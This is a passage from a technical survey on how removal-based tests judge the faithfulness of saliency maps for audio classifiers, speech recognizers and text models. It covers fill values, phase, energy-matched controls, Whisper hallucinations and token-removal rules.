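The wavelet method scores best only on insertion for the environmental sounds and only on FF for the street recordings. The negative FF for integrated gradients means that, in the median recording, removing the part marked as important raised the probability of the class. Kasmi and colleagues mention artifacts as a possible cause of negative values. In recordings with many overlapping sounds, the mask may also have removed sounds that counted against the class.

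The choice of units to remove has a large effect on the scores. When Kasmi and colleagues applied the same method to the cells of a mel spectrogram instead of wavelets, its insertion score on the environmental sounds fell from 0.449 to 0.169, while its deletion score improved from 0.252 to 0.159. Wavelets and spectrogram cells divide the same sound differently, so removing the top 10% of each removes different parts of the sound, and comparing their scores tests the removal rule as well as the saliency map.

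### Correct maps with low scores

A saliency map can mark the right sound and still get a low FF. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) added a burst of noise to speech recordings and trained a classifier to detect it. A saliency map clearly marked the burst, but they found that FF is typically low in such cases because traces of the noise remain and the classifier still detects them.

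This happens because FF scales the sound using the mask's values, so a map with the correct order can fail if its values are too small. A value of 0.5 halves a cell's strength, which makes it only 6 dB quieter, and a value of 0.9 makes it only 20 dB quieter. A loud burst of noise is still easy to hear at that level. Deletion and insertion scores avoid this problem because they use only the order of the values and remove each part completely.

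Gupta and colleagues address this problem by ranking and removing whole phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. A speech recognizer finds the phoneme boundaries, the method pools the saliency inside each phoneme, and the mask removes the highest-ranked phonemes completely, at all frequencies. They tested this on detectors of speech from two synthesizers, with randomly chosen phonemes as a control.

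| Map | FF, Tacotron2 | FF, FastSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, original map | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients, whole phonemes | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Plain gradient, whole phonemes | 0.015 | 0.352 |
| Random phonemes | 0.037 | 0.27 |

Much of the improvement comes from removing whole phonemes, whichever ones they are. For FastSpeech2, removing random phonemes scores 0.27, compared with 0.35 for integrated gradients. The difference is evidence that the map contains useful information, and Gupta and colleagues found that it held after accounting for the length of the recording. For Tacotron2, however, the plain gradient did worse than random phonemes.

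The remedy therefore fixes the test more than the map. The test can now remove the evidence, which the soft mask failed to do, but the new map can show that an "s" mattered and no longer which frequencies within it mattered. Gupta and colleagues also chose how to prepare and pool the values separately for each synthesizer, preferring the options that gave higher FF, which favors their method. Turning the original map into an all-or-nothing mask of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on phoneme boundaries.

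### From a mask to a sound and back

Many tests convert the masked spectrogram back into a waveform, either because the model takes waveforms as input or because people need to listen to the result. Two properties of spectrograms make this conversion inexact.

The first is phase, which describes where each wave is in its cycle. A spectrogram usually shows only strength, but how two sounds combine also depends on phase. Suppose that in one cell a bark has strength 3, a voice has strength 4, and their waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. Their combined strength is 5, not 7. If a mask removes exactly the bark's strength, it leaves 2, which is only half the voice's strength. *Listen to Interpret* and L-MAC reuse the phase of the whole mixture when they convert the result to sound. Mancini and colleagues cite the resulting artifacts as a reason to produce waveforms directly.

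The other property is that analysis windows overlap. With 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, two or three windows cover each moment. If a test deletes one frame, the neighboring frames still contain much of the same sound. Suppose a steady tone is analyzed with a bell-shaped Hann window, and one frame is deleted. When the result is converted to a waveform by the standard inversion method and analyzed again, the deleted frame is still at about 34% of its original strength, and each neighbor has lost about 17%. In a long gap, this affects only the frames near the edges, but a mask of scattered single frames removes much less than it appears to, so the shape of a map can again affect its score.

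Applying the mask without returning to a waveform avoids the second conversion. García-Peguinho and colleagues do this in their study of fills, so the model receives exactly the masked cells they intended. However, a spectrogram edited this way may not correspond to any possible recording. L-MAC's formula for FF also applies the mask to the spectrogram, but listeners hear a waveform made from it. Converting that waveform back may give a somewhat different spectrogram, so the explanation they hear may not match the input the classifier scored.

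### Matching the energy removed

Audio language models answer questions about a recording or describe it in text. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) introduces STAG, which makes a time-frequency map for each word of a caption generated by such a model. STAG computes a time profile by applying the model's output layer to its internal vector at each moment of the audio. It computes a frequency profile by silencing each of ten frequency bands in turn and measuring how far the word's probability falls. It then multiplies the two profiles, so a word's map can't follow a siren whose pitch rises over time.

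They tested the maps on 1,025 sound events from 400 recordings, using the model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. For each event in a caption, they deleted the marked region, converted the rest to a waveform and kept the original caption fixed. The average log-probability of the event's tokens fell by 0.925, which corresponds to about 40% of the original probability. For the other events in the same captions, it fell by 0.562, which corresponds to about 57%. When the model wrote a new caption, it left out the target event in 59.5% of cases.

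The target lost more log-probability than the other events, which is evidence that the maps are selective. But the other events lost about 61% as much, so much of the effect isn't specific to the marked event. The mask may have removed parts of overlapping sounds, or the edited recording may have been harder for the model to process in general. STAG also has an advantage in this test because it finds its frequency bands by the same kind of deletion.

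A random control would help separate these effects, but it should match the mask's energy as well as its area. STAG's masks covered 26.0% of the time-frequency plane and removed 37.3% of the energy, so the marked cells had about 1.7 times as much energy on average as the others. A random mask of the same area would remove only about 26% of the energy on average, so it could do less damage simply because it removes quieter sound. Cascone and colleagues give no random or energy-matched comparison in the paper's main text. The random control in *Listen to Interpret* has a similar weakness. It removes as many frequency patterns as the explanation does on average, and its median effect is below 0.0001, against 0.113 for the explanation. But with 100 patterns learned from 50 kinds of sound, many randomly chosen patterns are probably almost silent in a given clip.

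To make an energy-matched control, the researcher can slide the mask to other times in the same recording and keep the positions where it removes nearly the same energy. The shifted masks cover the same frequencies and have the same number of edges, except for any lost at the ends of the recording. If the target is the only loud sound, no position will match, and the test can't separate importance from loudness. The researcher can also delete the loudest cells until the same amount of energy is gone. Like the edge detector on images, this control doesn't use the model, so a useful map should beat it.

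### Removing a rival sound

Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, avoid masks and separation software by making their own mixtures. To remove a sound, they leave it out of the mix, so nothing else changes. Their test, TRACE, asks an audio language model whether a particular sound is present and measures the margin

$$m=\log p(\text{present})-\log p(\text{absent})$$

They compute it for the full mixture ($m_f$), for the mixture without the target ($m_t$), and for the mixture without each rival sound ($m_j$). The answers are consistent if every version that contains the target has a higher margin than the version without it:

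$$H=\min\left(m_f,\ \min_j m_j\right)-m_t>0$$

In one example, a recording contains a creaking door and footsteps, and the question is whether a door creaks. Qwen3-Omni-30B's margin is 3.63 on the full recording. Removing the creak lowers the margin to 2.87, so a test that removes only the target sound would count in the model's favor. But removing the footsteps lowers it to 0.88, although the creak is still there.

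Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 3,456 mixtures. Of 18,911 correct answers, 6.3% failed the consistency condition, and checking only whether removing the target lowered the margin would have missed 42.5% of those failures. Among questions that a model answered correctly at every loudness level, the failure rate rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the target went from 5 dB louder than its rivals to 5 dB quieter. The increase remained when the researchers rescaled every edited mixture to its original loudness. A simulated detector that responded only to the sounds' summed loudness failed in 45.0% of cases, so loudness alone can't explain the models' answers.

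Rescaling the edited mixture restores its original overall level but doesn't equalize the energy of the removed sounds. In the door example, the removed sounds also have equal energy, because the creak and the footsteps were equally loud on average. Even so, removing the footsteps lowers the margin by 2.75, while removing the creak lowers it by only about 0.75.

With the margin as the output, a saliency map that ranks the footsteps above the creak would therefore get the better deletion score on this recording. It would also get the better insertion score, because the footsteps alone give a margin of 2.87 and the creak alone gives 0.88. The same map would be wrong if judged against the labeled position of the creak, but it is faithful because this model's answer about the door depends more on the footsteps.

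## Speech recognition and translation

A sound classifier gives one answer per recording, but a speech recognizer produces a transcript in which each word can depend on the words before it. Deleting the sound of one word can change later words whose sound is intact. The recognizer may also still output the deleted word, because the rest of the sentence makes it likely, or add words that nobody said. Each of these effects can change a deletion or insertion score even when the saliency map is unchanged.

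### Testing one word at a time

Trinh and Mandel (2020), in *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition*, tested a separate map for each word. The map marks a region of the spectrogram. The first run adds loud white noise everywhere outside that region, so a good map should keep the target word recognizable while the other words become unrecognizable. The second run adds noise only inside the region, which should do the opposite. Their structured saliency benchmark (SSBM) combines the two runs:

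$$\text{SSBM}=\frac{a_w-a_o}{1-e_1}+\frac{b_o-b_w}{e_2}$$

Here $a_w$ is the accuracy on target words in the first run, and $a_o$ is the accuracy on the other words in the same sentences. The same accuracies in the second run are $b_w$ and $b_o$. The noise covers a share $e_1$ of the sentence's energy in the first run and $e_2$ in the second. The other words act as a control, since damage that affects the whole sentence equally cancels out.

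The test used 100 sentences from recorded meetings, all of which the recognizer transcribed perfectly without noise. Bubble maps were made from 1,000 copies of each sentence with "bubble noise", which covers everything except randomly placed ovals. They mark the cells that tend to be audible when the recognizer gets the word right. The comparison maps mark the loudest cells in the word's time span. Bubble maps scored 6.5 and loudness maps 4.7. When the noise covered 89% of the energy, the recognizer still got 29% of the target words right with bubble maps and 22% with loudness maps. This is a modest lead over maps that ignore the recognizer's responses, and the test favored bubble maps because it also uses noise.

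Dividing by energy can favor maps that mark very little, because both divisors are roughly the share of energy inside the marked region. A map that marks 2% of the energy and produces accuracy gaps of 0.05 in each run scores 5.0. A map that marks 15% and produces gaps of 0.35 scores 4.7, although it isolates the word much better. The comparison at equal energy avoids this problem.

The test also treats the words as independent, which is the larger difficulty. If noise on "Paris" turns "we left Paris at noon" into "we left pairs of shoes", the recognizer also gets "at noon" wrong, although the sound of those words is intact. The test counts this against the map, even though the map marked the right sound. Trinh and Mandel's recognizer already linked neighboring words through an n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it. Autoregressive recognizers link each word to the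 entire transcript so far.

### Scoring the whole sentence

Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, therefore scored complete sentences. SPES (Spectrogram Perturbation for Explainable Speech-to-text Generation) is also the name of their method for making maps. It groups neighboring cells of similar energy into patches at three sizes, hides about half of the patches at random, and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible tokens before and after. After 20,000 random masks, a cell's importance is the average change over the masks that hid it:

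$$S=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

where $M_i$ is 0 for hidden cells and 1 for the rest, and $r_i$ is the KL divergence for mask $i$. A second map, from 2,000 masks, shows how much each earlier token in the transcript mattered.

The deletion test standardizes the tokens' spectrogram maps and averages them into one map per sentence. It then removes the top-ranked cells in steps of 5%, has the model write a new transcript each time, and computes the word error rate (WER) over the whole test set. Removing the cells that a faithful map ranks highest should make errors rise quickly, so a larger area under the WER curve is better. For translation, the test uses BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference translation. BLEU falls as the output gets worse, so a smaller area is better.

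The fill value is zero, which equals the recording's mean energy after normalization. SpecAugment also filled random gaps with zeros during training, so Fucci and colleagues expected zeros to cause fewer invented words than an unfamiliar value.

The researchers tested the saliency maps on recordings of TED talks, using a speech recognizer and two translation models they had trained. The first baseline masks single cells instead of patches, and the second is an improved version of bubble noise. The last four rows of the table each give results for SPES with one part changed.

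| Map | Recognition, WER (higher is better) | English to German, BLEU (lower) | English to Spanish, BLEU (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| One patch size instead of three | 92.22 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Regular grid instead of energy patches | 90.73 | 2.84 | 2.93 |
| Same number of patches for every length | 92.37 | 2.35 | 2.46 |
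| Token probability instead of KL | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 |

SPES's recognition score is close to the maximum. The recognizer's normal WER is 10.8%, so even a map whose first step raised the WER to 100% would score only about 97.8.

Replacing KL divergence with the change in one token's probability causes the largest loss, 5.1 points on recognition. Using a regular grid instead of patches that follow the shapes of sounds lowers the score by only 1.8 points, although Fucci and colleagues stress the importance of those patches. Most of the 21-point lead over single-cell maps must therefore come from masking cells in blocks. Blocks can make a map more accurate, because 20,000 masks give better estimates for a few thousand patches than for tens of thousands of cells. They can also raise the score through their shape alone, because scattered gaps do little harm to recognition. The published comparison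 does not include a random order with gaps of matching shape, which would separate these effects.

SPES leads bubble noise partly because it used more masks, while bubble noise used only 1,000. With 1,000 masks, SPES scored 75.22 with its usual patches and 79.71 with larger ones, which cut its lead from 27.5 points to between 10 and 15. SPES also hides cells with the same fill as the deletion test, whereas bubble noise hides them with noise. Fucci and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods by their deletion scores on validation recordings, and SPES's scores there ranged from 78.55 to 95.37 depending on the settings.

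Averaging the maps removes the problem of later words changing, but it discards the link between each map and its word. Swapping the maps for "so" and "step" would leave the sentence's average map, and therefore its deletion score, unchanged, whereas Trinh and Mandel's test would detect the swap. Fucci and colleagues offer separate evidence of this link. Saliency was higher inside a word's time span than outside it, and maps for "so" highlighted the high frequencies of the "s". This supports the maps' plausibility, but it doesn't test whether the recognizer needed those sounds.

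WER and BLEU also compare the output with a human reference, not with the model's original output. If the model transcribes "Austin" as "Boston", a correct map marks the sound that led to "Boston". Removing that sound can't make the word more wrong and may even correct it, so marking it doesn't improve the map's score. Using the model's original transcript as the reference would fix this.

### The cap on the word error rate

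WER has no upper limit, because a recognizer can insert any number of words. If the reference has 20 words and the recognizer inserts 200 extra words by repeating a phrase, the WER is at least 1,000%. A few such transcripts could largely determine the area under the curve. Fucci and colleagues therefore cap WER at 100%, citing instability from long hallucinations (text with no basis in the recording).

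The cap gives the same score of 100 to very different failures: a blank transcript, 20 wrong words, and 20 correct words followed by 200 invented ones. In the last case, the recognizer lost none of the evidence that the map marked.

Speech recognizers can invent words even when no speech is missing. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added non-speech sounds before or after short speech recordings and transcribed the results with Whisper large-v3, a widely used recognizer from OpenAI. The average word error rate (WER) was 104.8%. Deleting repeated passages and a list of commonly invented phrases from the transcripts lowered it to 17.1%, so most of the errors were additions.

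The score also depends on whether the cap applies to each recording's error rate or to the combined rate, which the SPES paper's footnote doesn't specify. Suppose the recognizer transcribes one ten-word recording perfectly and adds 40 words to another. Capping each recording's rate at 100% gives an average of 50%. The combined rate is 40 errors in 20 words, or 200%, which is capped to 100%. Reporting missing, substituted and inserted words as three separate curves would make the cap unnecessary.

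### Text invented from silence

Three recent studies found that Whisper large-v3 often invents text when it receives no speech. Barański and colleagues tested it on a large collection of environmental sounds, noise and silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) included room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room, in its tests. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) used Whisper's default filter, which discards a transcript if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6.

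| Recordings without speech | Share with invented text | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| 600 clips of music | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| 800 environmental sounds, with the filter | 44.25% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| 8,732 city sounds, with the filter | 76.08% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |

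About a quarter of the invented transcripts in Barański and colleagues' collection were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Zolkepli explains that Whisper writes text with a language model guided by sound. When the sound provides little evidence, the model defaults to text that was common in its training.

A deletion test leaves some speech in place for most of the curve, so evidence on partly masked speech is more relevant. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the signal, as much as a deletion test removes after six steps of 5%. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words across the dataset, and 86% of the insertions were repetition loops. Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365, and 35% were loops. Loops made up less than 2% of insertions for wav2vec2, which had no language model, so Whisper's loops probably come from the decoder that generates its text.

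On a deletion curve, loops make errors rise faster, which improves the map's score. A map could therefore outscore others because its gaps tend to trigger loops, even if it marks the wrong sounds. The length of the gaps may matter too. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 non-speech sounds to set lengths, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty seconds. If gaps within speech have a similar effect, a map that creates one long gap would score differently from one that creates many short gaps, for reasons unrelated to importance.

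On an insertion curve, the problem begins with the empty input. If the recognizer generates a long repetitive loop from it, restoring almost any sound may stop the loop, and the saliency map gets credit for the improvement. If the recording consists only of the words "thank you", Whisper may transcribe it perfectly before the test restores any sound. With the no-speech filter on, the same empty input may give a blank transcript and a WER of exactly 100%. The text-generation settings are therefore part of the removal rule. Fixed-response scoring avoids invented text.

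### Steps longer than a word

A 30-second recording has 3,000 frames of 10 milliseconds each. A 0.3-second word takes up 30 of them, or 1%. A 5% deletion step removes 150 frames, or 1.5 seconds of sound, so the word disappears in the first step whether a map ranks its frames first or after 120 irrelevant ones.

Suppose the model gives the word a probability of 0.90 until all 30 frames are gone and 0.10 afterwards.

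| Position of the word in the ranking | Deletion score, 5% steps | Deletion score, 1% steps | First 5% of the curve only, 1% steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1% | 0.120 | 0.104 | 0.18 |
| Between 4% and 5% | 0.120 | 0.136 | 0.82 |

Finer steps reveal the difference, but it stays small because 95% of the full area's weight falls after the word is gone. Computing the area over only the first 5% makes the difference clear.

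The same problem affects spectrogram cells. *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025), a later study using SPES maps, treats only the top 3% of cells as salient for each token, so the first 5% step would remove all of them. A sentence-level test is less affected, because its top 5% can include cells from many words, and removing a few important cells from each may be enough to change the transcript.

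Percentage steps also make scores for short and long recordings hard to compare. A 5% step removes 0.25 seconds from a five-second clip but 1.5 seconds from a 30-second one. Whisper pads every input to 30 seconds, so if the test takes its percentages from the padded spectrogram, one 5% step can remove 30% of a five-second clip.

Long recordings also tend to get coarser maps. When Fucci and colleagues let the number of patches grow with the length of the recording, SPES's deletion score fell steadily as recordings got longer, probably because 20,000 masks cover too few of the possible combinations of patches. Above 30 seconds, the score was 7.49 points lower than with a fixed number of patches. Fucci and colleagues therefore stopped increasing the number of patches at 7.5 seconds for recognition, which makes the patches in a 30-second recording about four times as large as those in a 7.5-second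 one.

One solution is to use steps of 0.5% up to the first 5% and steps of 5% after that. This takes 30 runs per curve instead of 21. For word-level maps, the number of runs grows with the number of words. A 30-second recording with 75 words would need about 2,100 runs instead of 1,400, even if all the curves share the runs on the intact and empty inputs.

Another solution is to remove whole words. Forced alignment, which matches a known transcript to the sound, finds where each word starts and ends. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) used it to replace chosen words with silence or white noise in training and testing. Shen and colleagues also found that silencing whole words gave more repeatable maps for spoken commands. With the transcript held fixed, 76 runs on the 75-word recording would show how removing each word's sound affects every word of the output. The drawbacks are that the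 test can no longer distinguish sounds or frequencies within a word, alignment errors leave part of a word behind, and long words lose more sound than short ones.

### LEAF-X on two recognizers

LEAF-X, which Ranjan and colleagues presented at Interspeech 2026, produces a saliency map over the audio frames for each output token. It starts from the model's attention weights and gives more influence to heads that focus on few frames. It then combines the layers and can adjust the result by how much the token's probability depends on each weight and each layer. In their tests, removing the preference for focused heads hurt the results most.

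The method was applied to Whisper large-v3 on audiobook recordings and to Canary-Qwen-2.5B on TED talks. Canary-Qwen-2.5B connects a speech encoder to a large language model. D-AOPC, the deletion measure, is computed with the preceding tokens held fixed, so one wrong word can't alter the next. Localization measures how much the top-ranked frames overlap with the word's position from forced alignment. SaCo is another method that combines attention with gradients.

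| Method | D-AOPC, Whisper (lower is better) | D-AOPC, Canary-Qwen (lower) | Localization, Whisper (higher) | Localization, Canary-Qwen (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

LEAF-X has the best D-AOPC on both models, but it leads SaCo by only 0.06 and 0.04. Ranjan and colleagues estimate the standard deviation across recordings and runs at 0.03 to 0.07 for Whisper and 0.03 to 0.08 for Canary-Qwen, so the lead over SaCo is uncertain. The lead over LIME is much larger than this variation.

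The rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 uses a separate minimum and maximum for each measure and dataset, so the 0.45 on Whisper and the 0.48 on Canary-Qwen are on different scales. If the minimum and maximum came from the methods' averages, the best method would score 0 and the worst 1. No method does, so they must come from other values, perhaps those of individual recordings. Percentage changes, including the 32% improvement in faithfulness that the abstract reports, also depend on where the scale starts. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 is 25%, but if the scale started 0.30 higher, the same change would be from 0.30 to 0.15, or 50%.

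Ranjan and colleagues also plot insertion and deletion curves, using token accuracy for insertion and WER for deletion. They call the curves "complementary proxy evidence" and say the curves don't prove full causal sufficiency. This caution is justified, because the WER curve can include invented text and changes to later words, both of which D-AOPC excludes.

Attention is also limited as evidence about sound because Whisper's text-to-audio attention points to the encoder's internal vectors, each of which already mixes information from many frames. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of attention with saliency maps and found that it captured only about 50% of the input's relevance. The comparison uses the saliency maps as the reference, so part of the gap may come from errors in those maps. LEAF-X refines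 raw attention considerably, but most of its steps still start from the same attention weights.

### When context restores a deleted word

A recognizer can transcribe a word correctly after the test has removed its sound. In the SPES maps, saliency for the token "years" was scattered widely across the audio, and Fucci and colleagues found that the model often relied on a preceding number in the transcript instead. Question marks and closing brackets also depended heavily on earlier text.

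The surrounding sound can also help a model recover a missing speech sound. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the hood*, put noise and silent gaps into English words and invented words to study how wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper restore missing speech sounds. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) examined natural gaps, in which speakers drop the final "t" or "d" of words such as "hand". A small classifier trained on the encoder's vectors for the remaining "n" distinguished "nt" words from "nd" words with about 95% accuracy for Whisper-small. The test used new speakers but not necessarily new words, so the classifier may have recognized whole words. Either way, the vectors for the remaining sound contained information about the missing one.

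Speech recognizers can't always restore silenced words from context. In two examples from *Read My Lips* (2026), with spans of two and ten words silenced, Whisper's transcripts contained wrong words. Restoration probably works best for single, predictable words. It may also be stronger in recognizers built on large language models, which *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) says can rely on language patterns at the expense of the sound.

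A speech recognition model can restore a deleted word from its context, which gives a correct saliency map a bad deletion score. Suppose a recording contains "twenty years ago" and "she moved to Denver", and the model gives both "years" and "Denver" a probability of 0.95. Deleting each word's own sound lowers the probability of "years" only to 0.90, but lowers that of "Denver" to 0.02. A map that ranks each word's own sound first therefore gets a poor deletion score for "years" and an excellent one for "Denver". The average score over a transcript depends partly on how predictable the words are.

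As with the two copies of "fire", the deletion score correctly shows that the model didn't need the sound of "years" to output the word, but the map can still score well on an insertion test if restoring that sound alone makes the model output the word again.

Researchers can measure how much the text alone predicts. *TAD* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about audio, by replacing the recording with zeros and running the model again. The same comparison for word $i$ of a transcript is

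$$c_i=\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)-\log p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x_{\text{silent}})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the transcript up to that word. A small $c_i$ means that the earlier text predicts the word almost as well without any sound. If the deletion test uses silence as its fill and keeps the earlier text fixed, this needs no extra run, because the last point of the curve is the second term. It misses help from later sounds, however. If "New" is missing from "New York", the sound of "York" can restore it, but a silent recording has no "York" either. Removing only the word's own sound covers this case, so it is worth reporting both results and scoring predictable and unpredictable words separately.

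A complete explanation of a predictable word also has to include the earlier text. SPES makes a map for that text, but its deletion test removes only sound. In validation, the deletion score stayed between 94.42 and 94.50 as SPES went from masking earlier tokens 10% of the time to 90%, so the score is almost useless for judging the text maps. A fuller test for "years" would remove both the sound of "years" and the word "twenty" in the transcript so far, then compare the result with removing either one alone.

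## Removing tokens from text

Text has no equivalent of silence, so removing a word means closing the gap it leaves, replacing it with another token or hiding it from the model. Each method does more than remove the information the word carried.

### One missing word

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The film was not dull" as positive, and the test removes "not".

| Removal rule | What the model receives | What else changes | Seen in training |
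|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out | The film was dull | Later words move up one place | Only when the result is normal text |
| Mask token | The film was (mask) dull | A symbol marks the gap | BERT and similar models |
| Attention mask | The film was (hidden) dull | Position four is missing | Mostly for padding |
| End-of-sequence token | The film was (end) dull | "Dull" seems to start a new text | GPT-2, between documents |
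| Padding token | The film was (padding) dull | A meaningless token | Usually hidden from the model |
| Zeroed embedding | The film was (zeros) dull | A vector that belongs to no word | No common model |
| Plausible word | The film was rather dull | A new meaning | All models, if the word fits |

Removing "not" from "The film was not dull" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The model's "positive" output falls because the input is now a negative review, not because it has lost information. Removing "dull" instead leaves "The film was not", which is incomplete. Deletion can therefore produce a natural or an unnatural input, depending on the word removed. Tokens can also be pieces of words. If the software splits "unwatchable" into "un" and "watchable", removing "un" changes a harsh criticism into mild praise.

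Cutting tokens also shifts the position of every token after them. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token, so the later tokens get different vectors. Llama models encode the distances between tokens, so a cut changes only the distances between tokens on opposite sides of it. Cutting one token shifts later tokens by one place, but cutting 200 tokens from a review can move the last word by 200 places.

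Replacing a removed token with a mask token avoids the shift, and the mask token is common in BERT's pretraining data because BERT was trained to predict masked words. Most models that generate text have no mask token. GPT-2 has neither a mask nor a padding token, so Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) replaced removed tokens with the end-of-sequence token in *Normalized AOPC*.

A plausible substitute keeps the grammar and the length, but any single word adds a claim of its own. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every word that could stand in the gap. For a prompt $x$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

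$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{\setminus\mu})\;p(r\mid x_{\mu\to w})}$$

Here $w$ runs over the vocabulary, $p(w\mid x_{\setminus\mu})$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt, and $x_{\mu\to w}$ is the prompt with $w$ in the gap. When one token is missing, the sum has one term per vocabulary entry. When two are missing and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, it has 2.5 billion terms, so a deletion test could use this rule only by sampling. A predictable word gets a score near zero because the average gives most of its weight to the prompt with that word restored, much as an image generator restores removed snow.

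### ERASER and the early objections

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) made comprehensiveness and sufficiency the usual scores for text. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. To score a full ranking of tokens, they remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the drops. They also scored random rankings for comparison, and wrote that they did not claim their metrics were the best.

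Each percentage represents more tokens in longer texts. The benchmark's medical articles average 4,761 tokens, so 1% is about 48 tokens. Its sentence pairs, from the e-SNLI dataset, average 16 tokens, so even 5% is less than one token. On those pairs, attention maps had a sufficiency of 0.583, against 0.487 for random rankings. Lower sufficiency is better, so attention did worse than chance on this score, though slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness.

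The main objection was that a text with missing words looks unlike anything in the training data. Hase and colleagues tested how much this depends on the removal rule. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least with the mask token and the attention mask. Cutting tokens out lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than the attention mask did, and zeroing embeddings lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. Averaging over words from a generator was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

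Hase and colleagues removed the same tokens under every rule, so they treat lost accuracy as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This is less convincing when a rule replaces the tokens with generated words. A generator that completes "The film was" may write "awful", which is ordinary text but can lower accuracy because it is evidence for the wrong label.

Training on texts with gaps nearly erased the differences between the rules and also changed the scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, a random search for the best tokens to remove reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models but 31.6 on models trained this way. Hase and colleagues think the scores differ because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of tokens that pushes the model's confidence close to 0 or 1.

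Even a mask token that the model knows well can have a special meaning. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia from speech transcripts by predicting a word at a mask token to complete the phrase "Patient has diagnosis". The deletion and insertion tests use the same token to hide words of the transcript. At the 50% step of the insertion test, the effect on this model's dementia probability was −0.09, so restoring the supposed evidence made the diagnosis less likely. The effect was +0.12 both for an ordinary BERT classifier and for a classifier that received the same prompt but didn't give its answer at the mask token.

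Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the cause is either how the model makes its prediction or how the saliency method behaves when one position decides the answer. The fill may also contribute, because the model could treat dozens of extra mask tokens as extra places for an answer. Repeating the test with an attention mask instead would help separate this effect from the causes they suspect.

### Testing a map against random words

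Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn the random control into a statistical test for each text. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. The test keeps the 20% of tokens that the map ranks highest, removes the rest and computes the share of the original score that remains:

$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(x_{\text{kept}})-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)}$$

Here $s(\varnothing)$ is the model's score for an empty text. This sufficiency test repeats the comparison with 50 random sets of the same size. The map's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats.

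The test uses two rules for removing tokens when the model generates text. The first deletes the tokens that the saliency map did not select. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that reveal a label. In the paper's example, the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" scores 0.78 intact, an empty text scores 0.50, and the map selects "gorgeous" and "seductive".

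| | Cutting out | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Because ties count as losses, a map that chooses words at random wins less than 50% of the time on short texts. Five words contain only ten pairs, so a random pair is identical to the map's own pair one time in ten. A map that chose two of the five words at random would win about 45% of the time. In longer texts, identical sets are too rare to matter.

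Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient maps for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. The four English datasets were short film reviews, long film reviews, the e-SNLI sentence pairs and news articles. When they cut tokens out of the text, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and map had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradient maps.

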